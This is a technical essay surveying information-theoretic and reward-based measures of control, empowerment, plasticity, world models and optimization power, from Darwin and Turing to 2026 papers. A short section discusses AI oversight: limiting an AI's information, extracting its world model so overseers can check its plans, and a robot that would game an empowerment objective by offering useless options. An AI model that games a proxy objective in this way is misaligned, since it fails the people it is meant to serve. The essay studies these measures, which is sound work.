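### Natural selection in 1859

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) has no central quantity. Darwin argued that living things vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that more are born than can survive, so traits that help survival should become more common. He could not calculate how quickly this would happen, because he did not know how inheritance works.

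Some of other people's calculations counted against Darwin. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that if offspring are a blend of their parents, breeding with ordinary neighbours will dilute a useful new trait. If the trait halves in each generation, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten. William Thomson, who had defined absolute temperature, estimated in 1862 from the Earth's loss of heat that its crust had solidified between 20 million and 400 million years ago. Many people thought this was too recent for evolution by small steps. Both arguments rested on false assumptions. Genes do not blend, and heat does not move as Thomson supposed through the Earth, which is about 4.5 billion years old.

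Darwin could still make a prediction that might have failed. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly a foot long, and concluded that the island must have a moth with a tongue 10 or 11 inches long. Entomologists described one in 1903.

Within about 20 years of the publication of *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, most biologists accepted that species had evolved from common ancestors. But many doubted that natural selection was the main cause until the 1920s and 1930s, when population geneticists supplied the missing mathematics. In 1924, for example, J. B. S. Haldane calculated that dark peppered moths around Manchester must have left about 50 per cent more offspring than pale ones to have spread as fast as they did. Natural selection shows that a theory can be right and very fruitful without a central quantity. It is weaker evidence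 that a theory can do without one indefinitely, because calculations like Haldane's helped persuade the doubters.

### Computability in 1936

The mathematician David Hilbert wanted a mechanical procedure that could decide whether any given statement of logic follows from the axioms. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that there is none. To do this, they first had to define "mechanical procedure". Turing's definition uses an idealized machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules.

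The theory's best-known result today is that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

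This result separates problems that a program can solve from problems that none can, without using a number. It still has operational meaning, because programmers know from it that there is no point looking for H. The theory also has something like independent routes. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's, and a third came from work by Kurt Gödel, yet all three cover exactly the same functions. That agreement is a major reason people trust the definition.

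### Whether agent foundations resembles computer science

Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* uses computability as a model for the field. Altair argues that computation is the same whether it runs on gears or on transistors, so once people had the right definition, they could make progress without checking it against reality. He doubts that Archimedes could have worked out the theory, since Archimedes had no experience of anything like a computer, but thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have done so in the nineteenth century if they had needed to. People also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Altair thinks researchers have likewise seen enough agents in their own lives already, and mainly need to understand the information they have.

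In the longest reply, an anonymous commenter suggests that computation may be a one-off. Many ideas make intuitive sense, but few have turned out to have such a neat definition, and people remember the few. The commenter adds that experience is still needed to learn where a theory applies. A proof that an algorithm is fast in principle is little use if the algorithm would take far too long on any real input. Researchers can also test their ideas on humans and current AI models. If a theory of agents cannot explain anything about either, the commenter sees no reason to trust it about more powerful systems.

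Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, suggests that agents may resemble the systems studied in complex systems research, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the rest. Nate Showell compares the field to string theory, which physicists have not yet been able to test. Altair answers that the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that a few years of work have not yet produced one definite enough to check.

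The commenter aysja defends the approach by pointing out that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that pure thought has produced some of the most valuable ideas in science, including Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses theory because most theories fail, but it doesn't help identify which theories will succeed.

Altair also wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers objected that Turing was working on Hilbert's problem in pure mathematics and that his practical work came later. Altair replied that the claim had only been an impression. If the readers are right, computability is an even clearer example of how a theory can become useful without experiments. But it would be a worse precedent for solving a practical problem on purpose, because Turing was free to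 choose a question that mathematics could settle.

The agreement between Church's and Turing's definitions of computability suggests a test for agent foundations that doesn't require experiments. If researchers who start from different ideas of agency keep arriving at definitions that pick out the same systems, that would be good evidence that they have found something real.

### What separates Hull from Shannon

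Like channel capacity, habit strength has a zero and a unit. An experimenter can estimate it by fitting a curve to a rat's performance, much as an engineer can estimate capacity by counting a line's errors. The first two of the five questions therefore do little to distinguish Hull's quantity from Shannon's, although the second is a serious problem for Φ.

Having independent ways to estimate the central quantity only slightly distinguishes Shannon's theory from Hull's. By 1949 Hull had several ways to estimate reaction potential, including how quickly an animal responds and how many times it responds without reward before giving up. Comparing these estimates could have tested his theory, as comparing two ways of finding mercury's entropy tested the Sackur-Tetrode equation. But each estimate had its own fitted constants, and the curve for unrewarded responses bent one way when training trials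 were close together and the other way when they were spread out, so agreement would have meant little. Shannon's evidence of this kind, from the redundancy of English, was also thin.

The clearest difference is that an engineer can use capacity to work out what no code can do on a given line, while a trainer can't use any law in Hull's system to work out what is impossible with a rat that has 75 habs.

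Hull's theory made many predictions that could have failed, while the coding theorem rests on a proof. Hull had no proof, so his quantity could be trusted only if its predictions held, and too many of them failed.

A central quantity shows that a theorist has committed to something definite enough for others to check. Hull believed that a clear statement, even a wrong one, would lead to the right answer sooner than a vague one. His critics could show where he was wrong because he had written down equations. Being this definite helps a field learn, but it is not evidence that the theory is true. Equations can also impress people who have not checked them. Hull wrote in his diary that "people apparently are impressed by the mere external appearance of rigor", and that he would bear this in mind when he wrote up his system. Anyone who proposes a measure of agency in bits should be able to say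 what a system that scores 3 bits cannot do.

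## Control and empowerment measured in bits, 2000 to 2025

Shannon's theorems give the limit on how much information a sender can transmit over a noisy channel. Since 2000, researchers have applied his measures of information to systems that act, such as controllers, robots and AI agents. The resulting quantities are in bits, and unlike with Hull's habit strength, researchers have proved theorems about several of them.

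### What a controller gains by observing

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much observing a system helps a controller control it. They measured control by how much it reduces the system's entropy, the uncertainty about its state. A thermostat, for example, narrows the range of possible room temperatures. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledged that control takes more than reducing entropy, but nobody can hold a system in a chosen state without reducing the uncertainty about it.

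A blind controller acts without any information about the system's present state, X. If the controller can observe X, its action, C, may depend on it. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

reduction in entropy with observation ≤ best blind reduction + I(X; C),

where I(X; C) is the mutual information between state and action. Each bit of information that goes into the choice of action therefore buys at most one extra bit of control.

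Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gave a short proof that a controller that observes a system can remove at most I(X; C) more bits of uncertainty than the best blind action could. Observation removes I(X; C) bits on average. The controller then faces a less uncertain system with nothing further to observe, so its action can remove no more than the best blind action could. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result as the controller is, so the limit holds for them too.

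The later paper also specifies that the best blind reduction must be the largest possible from any starting distribution. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of four states. Action A sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 alone. Action B sends 3 and 4 to state 1, and moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Either action, taken blindly, reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that observes which pair the machine is in gains 1 bit of information and can always send the machine to state 1. This removes all 2 bits, which is more than the 0.5 bits removed blindly plus the 1 bit of information. But if the machine starts in state 1 or 2 with equal chance, action A removes 1 bit blindly. Adding the 1 bit of information to that larger blind reduction gives the 2 bits that the controller removes.

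The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time meets the bound exactly. The cheese's position starts out uncertain by 1 bit, and the mouse's turn shares 0.28 bits with it. A blind mouse would find the cheese half the time, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, so the blind reduction is zero. The 80 per cent mouse leaves 0.72 bits, so it removes 0.28. Touchette and Lloyd worked through the same case using a controller that can flip a binary digit or leave it alone, and whose sensor is sometimes wrong.

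Meeting the bound depends on the circumstances as well as on information. If the cheese were on the left nine times out of ten, the initial uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits. If it acted on what it saw, the mouse would still find the cheese 80 per cent of the time, leaving 0.72 bits, so the outcome would become less certain. It would do better to ignore what it saw and always turn left.

The bound is useful for controlling chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. If every available action doubles the range of positions the system might be in, a controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step to stop the range growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller for one chaotic system, the logistic map. It held the system close to a chosen value from step 50 until they switched it off at step 150, when the erratic motion immediately returned. *Information-theoretic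 formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) later applied a related theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow.

The reduction in entropy, like capacity, does not depend on whether the mouse usually gets the cheese or usually misses it. A mouse that always runs away removes the whole bit of entropy, so it is a perfect controller by this measure even though it never gets the cheese.

### Empowerment

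Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings, or the most information that its choice of action could send to its sensors. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the measure with the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

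When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. The mouse can end up on the left or on the right, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If staying at the fork counted as a third outcome, it would be 1.58 bits. A mouse that runs from the cheese or turns at random also has 1 bit, because empowerment measures the influence available to an agent, not how the agent uses it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the link between a body and its surroundings, not of whatever controls the body.

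An agent's empowerment depends on what its sensors register and what it already knows. Suppose the mouse senses only whether it is eating. If it knows where the cheese is, the way it turns determines whether it eats, and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it doesn't know, each turn leads to cheese half the time, and its empowerment is 0 bits.

One of the first experiments put a simulated agent in a 10 × 10 maze. At each step it could move one square in one of four directions or stay put, and its sensor registered its location. Five steps allowed 3,125 possible action sequences, but many led to the same square, and empowerment depended only on how many different squares the agent could reach. In a large enough open space it could reach 61 squares, which is 5.9 bits. At the end of a long, narrow dead end it could reach only six, or 2.6 bits. Empowerment therefore tends to be highest in central, well-connected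 places, even though no one specifies a destination.

Researchers have used empowerment to motivate agents that have no set task, and such agents have balanced a simulated pole. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek a goal that offers it few options. For example, it would have no reason to fetch cheese from a dead end.

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard way to calculate empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts by giving all actions equal probability and compares the outcomes of each action with the average over all of them. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the most distinctive outcomes, and repeats the comparison and shift until the answer stops changing much. This soon becomes impractical because the number of action sequences grows so quickly. The maze agent would have about 95 trillion over 20 steps. *Efficient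 Empowerment* (2015) judged the algorithm too slow for robots to use as they move, and proposed an approximation. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the effect of actions on the future as approximately linear and adds random noise to the sensor. The calculation then resembles Shannon's for a noisy telephone line, and has a known solution. The researcher still has to choose which parts of the future state the sensor registers.

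### Plasticity

Empowerment measures an agent's influence on what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as a counterpart that measures how much observations influence the agent. It is the information that flows from an agent's observations to its later actions, maximized over a set of environments the researcher chooses. For the 80 per cent mouse at its usual fork, plasticity is the 0.28 bits of information shared between what it sees and how it turns, while a mouse that ignored the cheese would have zero.

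They proved two main results. The first is that, for any agent and environment that exchange signals, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment. This result follows almost directly from the definitions. Both agent and environment are rules that turn a history of signals into the next signal, so the definitions still apply when the two are swapped.

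The second result is a trade-off. Let the actions run from step a to step b and the observations from step c to step d. For a particular agent in a particular environment, the paper states that

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min{(b − a) log|O|, (d − c) log|A|},

where |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. Taken literally, this would allow no influence at all within a single step, so the lengths should presumably include both end points. The reasoning behind the trade-off is simple. The information shared by a series of actions and a series of observations splits exactly into a part that flows each way, and the total cannot exceed what the signals can hold.

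Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a different mouse, in a corridor where each room has a light and a lever. At one end the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing from it.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This condition is very easy to meet, since a thermostat in changeable weather would meet it. Oddly, their definition of plasticity also gives every agent a value of zero in a deterministic environment. A chess player facing a program that always answers the same moves in the same way would have no plasticity, however carefully the player studied the board. They suggest that measuring the effect on an agent's memory or beliefs would avoid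 this. They leave efficient ways to estimate plasticity to future work, so it is not yet clear that anyone can measure it in a real system.

### What a capable agent must know

The other result of 2025 concerns knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an AI agent cannot become good at many long tasks without learning how its environment works.

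The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent can see the current state. Each action's possible outcomes have fixed probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

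Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Someone who knows only how the agent responds to goals can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.8, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
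| 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 | no limit |
| 101 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.18 |
| 10,001 | 0.0057 | 0.0080 | 0.018 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible performance on long enough goals must have an accurate model.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever works with an unknown probability. An experimenter could let the agent choose between two goals for 100 pulls, having the lever work more than k times or having it work at most k times. For small k, a competent agent will choose the first. If it switches to the second when k is around 80, the lever probably works about 80 per cent of the time. The agent's choices contain this information whether or not anyone designed the agent to have a model.

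A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals they can reach with their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities, so an agent needs a world model only when it has to plan ahead.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the goal depth n that agents could handle increased. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that cannot see the full state.

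In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, they proved only that a regulator that minimizes entropy must always respond to the same state in the same way. A device that does the same thing in every state would satisfy this, but few people would call it a model. The 2025 theorem is much stronger because the recovered model predicts what will happen next, to within a stated error, but it doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan.

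### Whether these theorems limit harm

At least two of these results have operational meaning. An engineer can use the Touchette–Lloyd bound to calculate how much information a sensor must gather before a chaotic system can be controlled. The world-model theorem also implies a limit on what an ignorant agent can do. Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.5, and the best estimate of it that anyone can recover from an agent's choices is off by 0.1. Then the agent must do less than a tenth as well as possible on at least one goal of depth 501 or less.

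These limits on ability apply equally to helpful and harmful uses. Keeping information from an AI system would limit how precisely it could control things, but some harm requires no information. For example, opening a reservoir's drain empties it whatever the water level was before, which removes all uncertainty about the level without any observation and could leave a town without water. The world-model theorem covers agents that are competent at many goals, but doesn't show which goal any of them would pursue if left alone. Richens and colleagues suggest that, for safety, overseers could extract an agent's model and use it to check the consequences of the agent's plans.

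A result from November 2026 helps explain why information measures have this gap. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, considered a robot that is supposed to give a person more power. They compared the person's empowerment with their chances of achieving the goals they might have. Between these two they placed "goal revelation", the mutual information between the person's goal and what then happens. They proved that

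floor set by the chances of success ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

If people can reliably achieve their goals, the other two quantities must be fairly high, but the reverse does not hold. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. A robot can give the person a board of seven switches, none of which helps with any goal. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 possible histories, and empowerment is 9 bits. The robot can instead make all four goals achievable, but this allows only 13 distinguishable histories, so empowerment is 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore offer the switches.

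Goal revelation fails differently, because it can stay high when a person never gets what they want. Suppose a person with two possible goals achieves whichever one they pursue 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise gets neither. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other, it is still 0.9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that no quantity that stays the same when the goals swap labels can guarantee any chance of success. A measure of alignment would have to take account of which outcome someone wants, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that their own measure of success would be a safe objective by itself.

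### A proposed theory of value

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) proposes a more ambitious set of laws, modelled on Shannon's. It defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a resource into progress towards its goal. Its main theorem is that observing the world can raise an agent's growth rate by at most the mutual information between the world and what the agent perceives.

Suppose a gambler bets at even odds on which side the cheese is on, after seeing which way the 80 per cent mouse turns. The best long-run strategy is to put 80 per cent of the money on the side the mouse chose and 20 per cent on the other. The money then grows by an average of 0.28 bits, or about 21 per cent, per trial. If the gambler put 99 per cent on the mouse's side, the money would shrink by about 0.34 bits per trial on average. The limit has a clear operational meaning, but Qian acknowledges that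 it generalizes a result John Kelly published in 1956.

Qian calls the loss from wrong beliefs "misalignment". In AI safety the word usually refers to wrong goals. An AI that predicted the world perfectly but pursued a terrible goal would have no misalignment in Qian's sense.

The evidence also concerns prediction. Across 42 combinations of language model and task, growth on new questions rose by about 0.95 units for each unit of mutual information. Qian notes that the two are equal by arithmetic when calculated from the same answers. A close match on new questions therefore mainly shows that each model kept making similar mistakes. An earlier version of the paper also included a limit on the combined growth of a group of agents. Qian withdrew it after reviewers found a simple counterexample in which two agents both see the world perfectly and each grow at the maximum rate. The paper's limitations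 section still cites the withdrawn formula as a prediction that held.

The theory does have a separate law for goals, which predicts how far a population's average goal will drift from the intended one, given how much the agents' goals vary, how strongly the environment rewards drift, and how strongly overseers correct it. Qian tested the law in 72 runs with populations of agents running on a leading language model. The agents' goals converged in every run, leaving too little variation for the law to apply, and Qian now presents it only as a mathematical result.

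## Optimization power, 2007 to 2023

Channel capacity, empowerment and entropy reduction each have the same value for a mouse that runs to the cheese and one that runs away from it. Between 2007 and 2023, several researchers proposed measures based on rewards or preferences, whose scores depend on which outcome a system brings about.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a number, they let each environment send the agent rewards, so that the goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. An agent's universal intelligence is then

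sum of 2⁻ᴷ × V over all environments that a computer could simulate,

where V is the agent's average reward in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most. An agent that earns 0.9 in an environment with a 3-bit program gains 0.11 from it, while a perfect agent gains only 0.001 from one with a 10-bit program.

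Legg and Hutter justified these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

The fork with the cheese is one such environment. If cheese is the reward, the 80 per cent mouse earns 0.8 there on average, and a mouse that usually runs away earns 0.2. A clever mouse that didn't want cheese would also score badly, because the environment sets the goal.

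Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding K requires knowing which shorter programs would eventually produce the right output and which would run for ever without doing so, and no general method can decide this. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value but nobody can tell how close they are. They built a practical test by using randomly generated programs as environments. If coin tosses supply the bits, a particular 10-bit program turns up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and shorter programs turn up more often, so simple environments get their greater weight without anyone calculating K. The test ranked AI agents in a sensible order, but Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine, the computer or programming language that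 determines how long each program is.

Switching machines changes the program length K by at most the length of a translator that lets one machine run the other's programs. Someone who uses K to predict a sequence will therefore make only a limited number of extra mistakes on a worse machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents have no such guarantee.

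Their proof works with any policy that a computer can follow, such as always turning left. They constructed a machine that gives great weight to one environment. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of possible worlds as long as the agent turns left, but gives no reward after the first right turn. The weights can make an agent 99 per cent sure that it is in this trap. Its expected reward for turning right is then at most 0.0099, so it will keep turning left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from turning left. It will never find out that it is not in the trap, because the worlds look identical to an agent that only turns left.

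Any computable policy can therefore score close to the maximum on a suitable machine. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible score on its own machine but can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

A defender could reply that these machines are contrived and that no ordinary programming language has such traps built in, and the sensible ranking in the 2011 test is slight evidence for this. But nobody has defined "natural machine" in a way that rules out the contrived ones. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers allowing only machines that need a short translator on some standard machine, but points out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine. Entropy also depends on a reference choice, but Jaynes's chemists could use a piston to check the consequences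 of their choice.

### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a simpler measure in *Optimization* (2008). It requires only a ranking of the outcomes and a baseline distribution:

optimization power = log₂(1/P),

where P is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. If eight outcomes are equally likely, a system that achieves the second-best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

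If the baseline is a mouse that tosses a coin, reaching the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as missing it. The 80 per cent mouse therefore averages 0.8 bits, while a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time averages 0.2. The coin-tossing mouse averages 0.5 bits although it isn't optimizing anything, so an average score means little without the baseline's average for comparison.

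Like other scores in bits, these add up across independent tasks. Random attempts would match a 20-bit result about once in a million tries, but the score doesn't set a limit on what the system can do.

Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Nearly every other arrangement of its atoms would be useless as a vehicle, so the Corolla is highly optimized even though better cars are possible.

In a second essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky described the score as how surprised someone would be by a result if they thought nothing was optimizing for it. A high score is then evidence that something was. One reader objected that this depends on how well an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though luck would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

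An observer can also easily invent a preference after the event. After any sequence of 30 coin tosses, the observer could suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit the mind with 30 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky answered that a supposed preference must help predict later events by enough to offset the length of its description. The later measure MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness) is based entirely on this kind of prediction.

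### Easy targets and long searches

Legg objected in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target in an enormous space can be trivial to hit. On a smooth slope, for example, a very simple program can find the lowest point by always going downhill. But a larger target in a smaller space may be almost impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is.

Suppose a program's only aim is to print the smallest whole number it can, so it prints 0. It scores 33 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66 bits if it allows twenty, though the task is no harder. A reader of *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by Stuart Armstrong, gave another example. One program has to find the number to add to x to get z, which only takes subtraction. Another has to find settings that make a complicated logical formula true, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The two tasks can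 have the same chance of success by luck, in which case both programs would get the same score.

Yudkowsky replied that Legg was confusing how hard a problem feels, how much optimization goes into solving it, and how intelligent the solver is. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue only had to press a button to make it play another game, but Deep Blue still had to steer each game to a win. Its optimization power should therefore be compared with that of Garry Kasparov, the champion it played, not with the programmers' effort.

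Yudkowsky had offered the measure as a way to quantify "the power of a mind", but Legg objected that very simple programs on modest hardware could get huge scores without being powerful minds in any reasonable sense. He thought that only a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorems could deny this. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that any method's advantage on one class of problems is offset by its performance on the others. If all problems were equally likely, no method would be better than guessing, and a target's size would be a fair guide to its difficulty. Real problems usually have some structure, so Legg's objection holds when the measure is used to quantify minds, but not when it is used to quantify results.

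A related complaint is that the score leaves out effort. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, pointed out that if nobody counts the time or the number of attempts, the best method is usually to try everything. The best of 1,000 random options scores about 11 bits on average, and the best of a million about 21.

Armstrong answered in 2012 that time counts indirectly. If a system has to produce something within a year and is still searching when the year ends, it has achieved nothing and scores 0. This works for scoring a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline, but not for comparing two algorithms in general.

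Yudkowsky's own remedy was to treat intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. This measure gives an odd result for random search, because doubling the number of attempts adds only 1 bit. The search gets 0.011 bits per attempt over 1,000 attempts but 0.00002 over a million, so the same method would look about 500 times less intelligent because it ran longer.

Armstrong worried instead that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that scores 10,000 bits more than the best human one but is only slightly better, and that AI would be nothing to fear. A reader replied that such cases arise from the problem being solved. If half the options are already 99 per cent as good as possible, no optimizer can gain much. Both points seem right, and together they imply that a score in bits can't indicate how much an AI could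 change the world unless someone also knows how much improvement those bits would bring.

Yudkowsky conceded that optimization power can be measured exactly only in small, formal settings, and presented the measure as an ideal for other methods to approximate. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 post, objects that such a definition can't be used to track the pace of AI development.

### A world without the optimizer

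In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair asked what a baseline without optimization would mean for a real system. The baseline could be the world with the system's matter removed, the world with the system present but idle, or a history in which the system never existed. Defining the baseline is hard for an AI in a box, and Altair found it even harder for evolution or a forest fire.

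One reader suggested using random noise in place of the system's output as the baseline. For an AI that acts only through a network cable, the baseline would be every possible signal on the cable, all equally likely. One advantage is that a paralysed person would not seem less intelligent, since the comparison covers only signals that leave the brain. Altair objected that random output can do a great deal of damage. A car that does nothing stays parked, but a car with random steering hits things, so even a poor driver is a strong optimizer compared with random steering.

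The mouse example has the same problem. If the baseline is an idle mouse, which has probability 0 of reaching the cheese, then a mouse that reaches it 80 per cent of the time scores infinitely many bits.

Armstrong raised the deeper difficulty that the final state of the world includes the optimizer. To compare a world with the optimizer to one without it, someone must decide which differences to ignore, and a powerful optimizer may have changed almost everything.

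In 2023 Abram Demski, another agent foundations researcher, made a similar point about one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at each junction, but the visitor doesn't expect the friend to drive that way. If the friend took an unexpected turn, the visitor would still expect to reach the airport, because the friend would correct for it. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to forget that the friend is trying to get anywhere while remembering everything else. Demski suspected that any precise procedure for this would already require a way to detect agents, in which case the measure could be used to check a suspected agent but not to find one.

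Defenders accept that the score depends on someone's beliefs. In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one defender said that people should ask how surprising a result would be without an optimizer, even when they know there is one. A critic found this a strange way to measure something in the world and compared it to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predicts what people see. Nobody in the discussion offered a rule for what changes when those beliefs change, although thermodynamics has such a rule for entropy.

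### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) avoids this difficulty by not separating the optimizer from the rest of the world. Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a wide range of states, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Builders, their materials and a building site make up such a system, because the builders will repair a wall if someone knocks it down. Billiard balls moving on a table are not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

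Flint also gives a short program that finds the square root of 2 by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly making a small correction. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, later corrections will usually bring it back. The basin is smaller than Flint describes, since he says this works for any number. From −1 the program would settle on the negative root, and from 100 its corrections would overshoot by more and more.

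The definition classifies several of Altair's test cases. A ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimizing system. A bottle cap is not part of an optimizing system, because water that escapes the bottle has no tendency to return. A gas drifting towards equilibrium hardly qualifies, because nearly all its possible states are already close to equilibrium, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint refuses to say which part of a system does the optimizing. A person trying to make money needs a working liver, but calling the liver the optimizer makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

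Flint proposes three things to measure:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- *Duality* is how far someone can separate the part that optimizes from the part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality and a growing tree has very little.
- *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells might make the robot take the vase elsewhere, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different valley.

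The third could matter for safety, because a system that is easy to redirect is easier to correct and easier to misuse. But Flint gives no formula for any of them, and robustness would be hard to reduce to one number. Adding a robot that pushes the ball downhill helps the ball get past barriers, but one wrong bit in the robot's memory could then send the ball uphill. Deciding which system is more robust overall would require choosing how much each kind of disturbance counts. This is another reference choice, like choosing a baseline.

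### Utility as code length

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it is the same whether the best outcome is slightly or vastly better than the second-best. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), Wentworth used Shannon's theory of codes to express utilities in bits.

In an efficient code, an outcome with probability P takes about log₂(1/P) bits to describe. Wentworth proposed designing the code for a world in which good outcomes are common, with each outcome's probability proportional to 2ᵘ, where u is its utility. Each extra unit of utility then makes the description 1 bit shorter, so an agent that maximizes its average utility also minimizes the average length of the world's description in this code.

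If the mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, the code assigns a probability of 2/3 to reaching it. Describing a success then takes 0.58 bits, and describing a miss takes 1.58. If reaching the cheese has a utility of 10 instead, describing a miss takes 10 bits and describing a success takes almost none. The average description lengths are as follows.

| | Cheese worth 1 | Cheese worth 10 |
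|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing mouse | 1.08 bits | 5.00 bits |
| 80 per cent mouse | 0.78 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Bits saved | 0.30 | 3.00 |

The two utility functions represent the same preferences, but the mouse saves ten times as many bits with the second. Wentworth noted that the scale was free to vary. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that the number of extra bits is just the number of extra units of utility, so the method can't measure how much a system is optimizing.

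It is still a useful way to look at utility. The average description length equals the entropy of the actual outcomes plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of bits wasted by using a code designed for the wrong distribution. For the 80 per cent mouse and the first code, the entropy is 0.72 bits and the divergence is 0.06 bits. Wentworth therefore pictures a utility maximizer as making the world both more predictable and more like a particular model.

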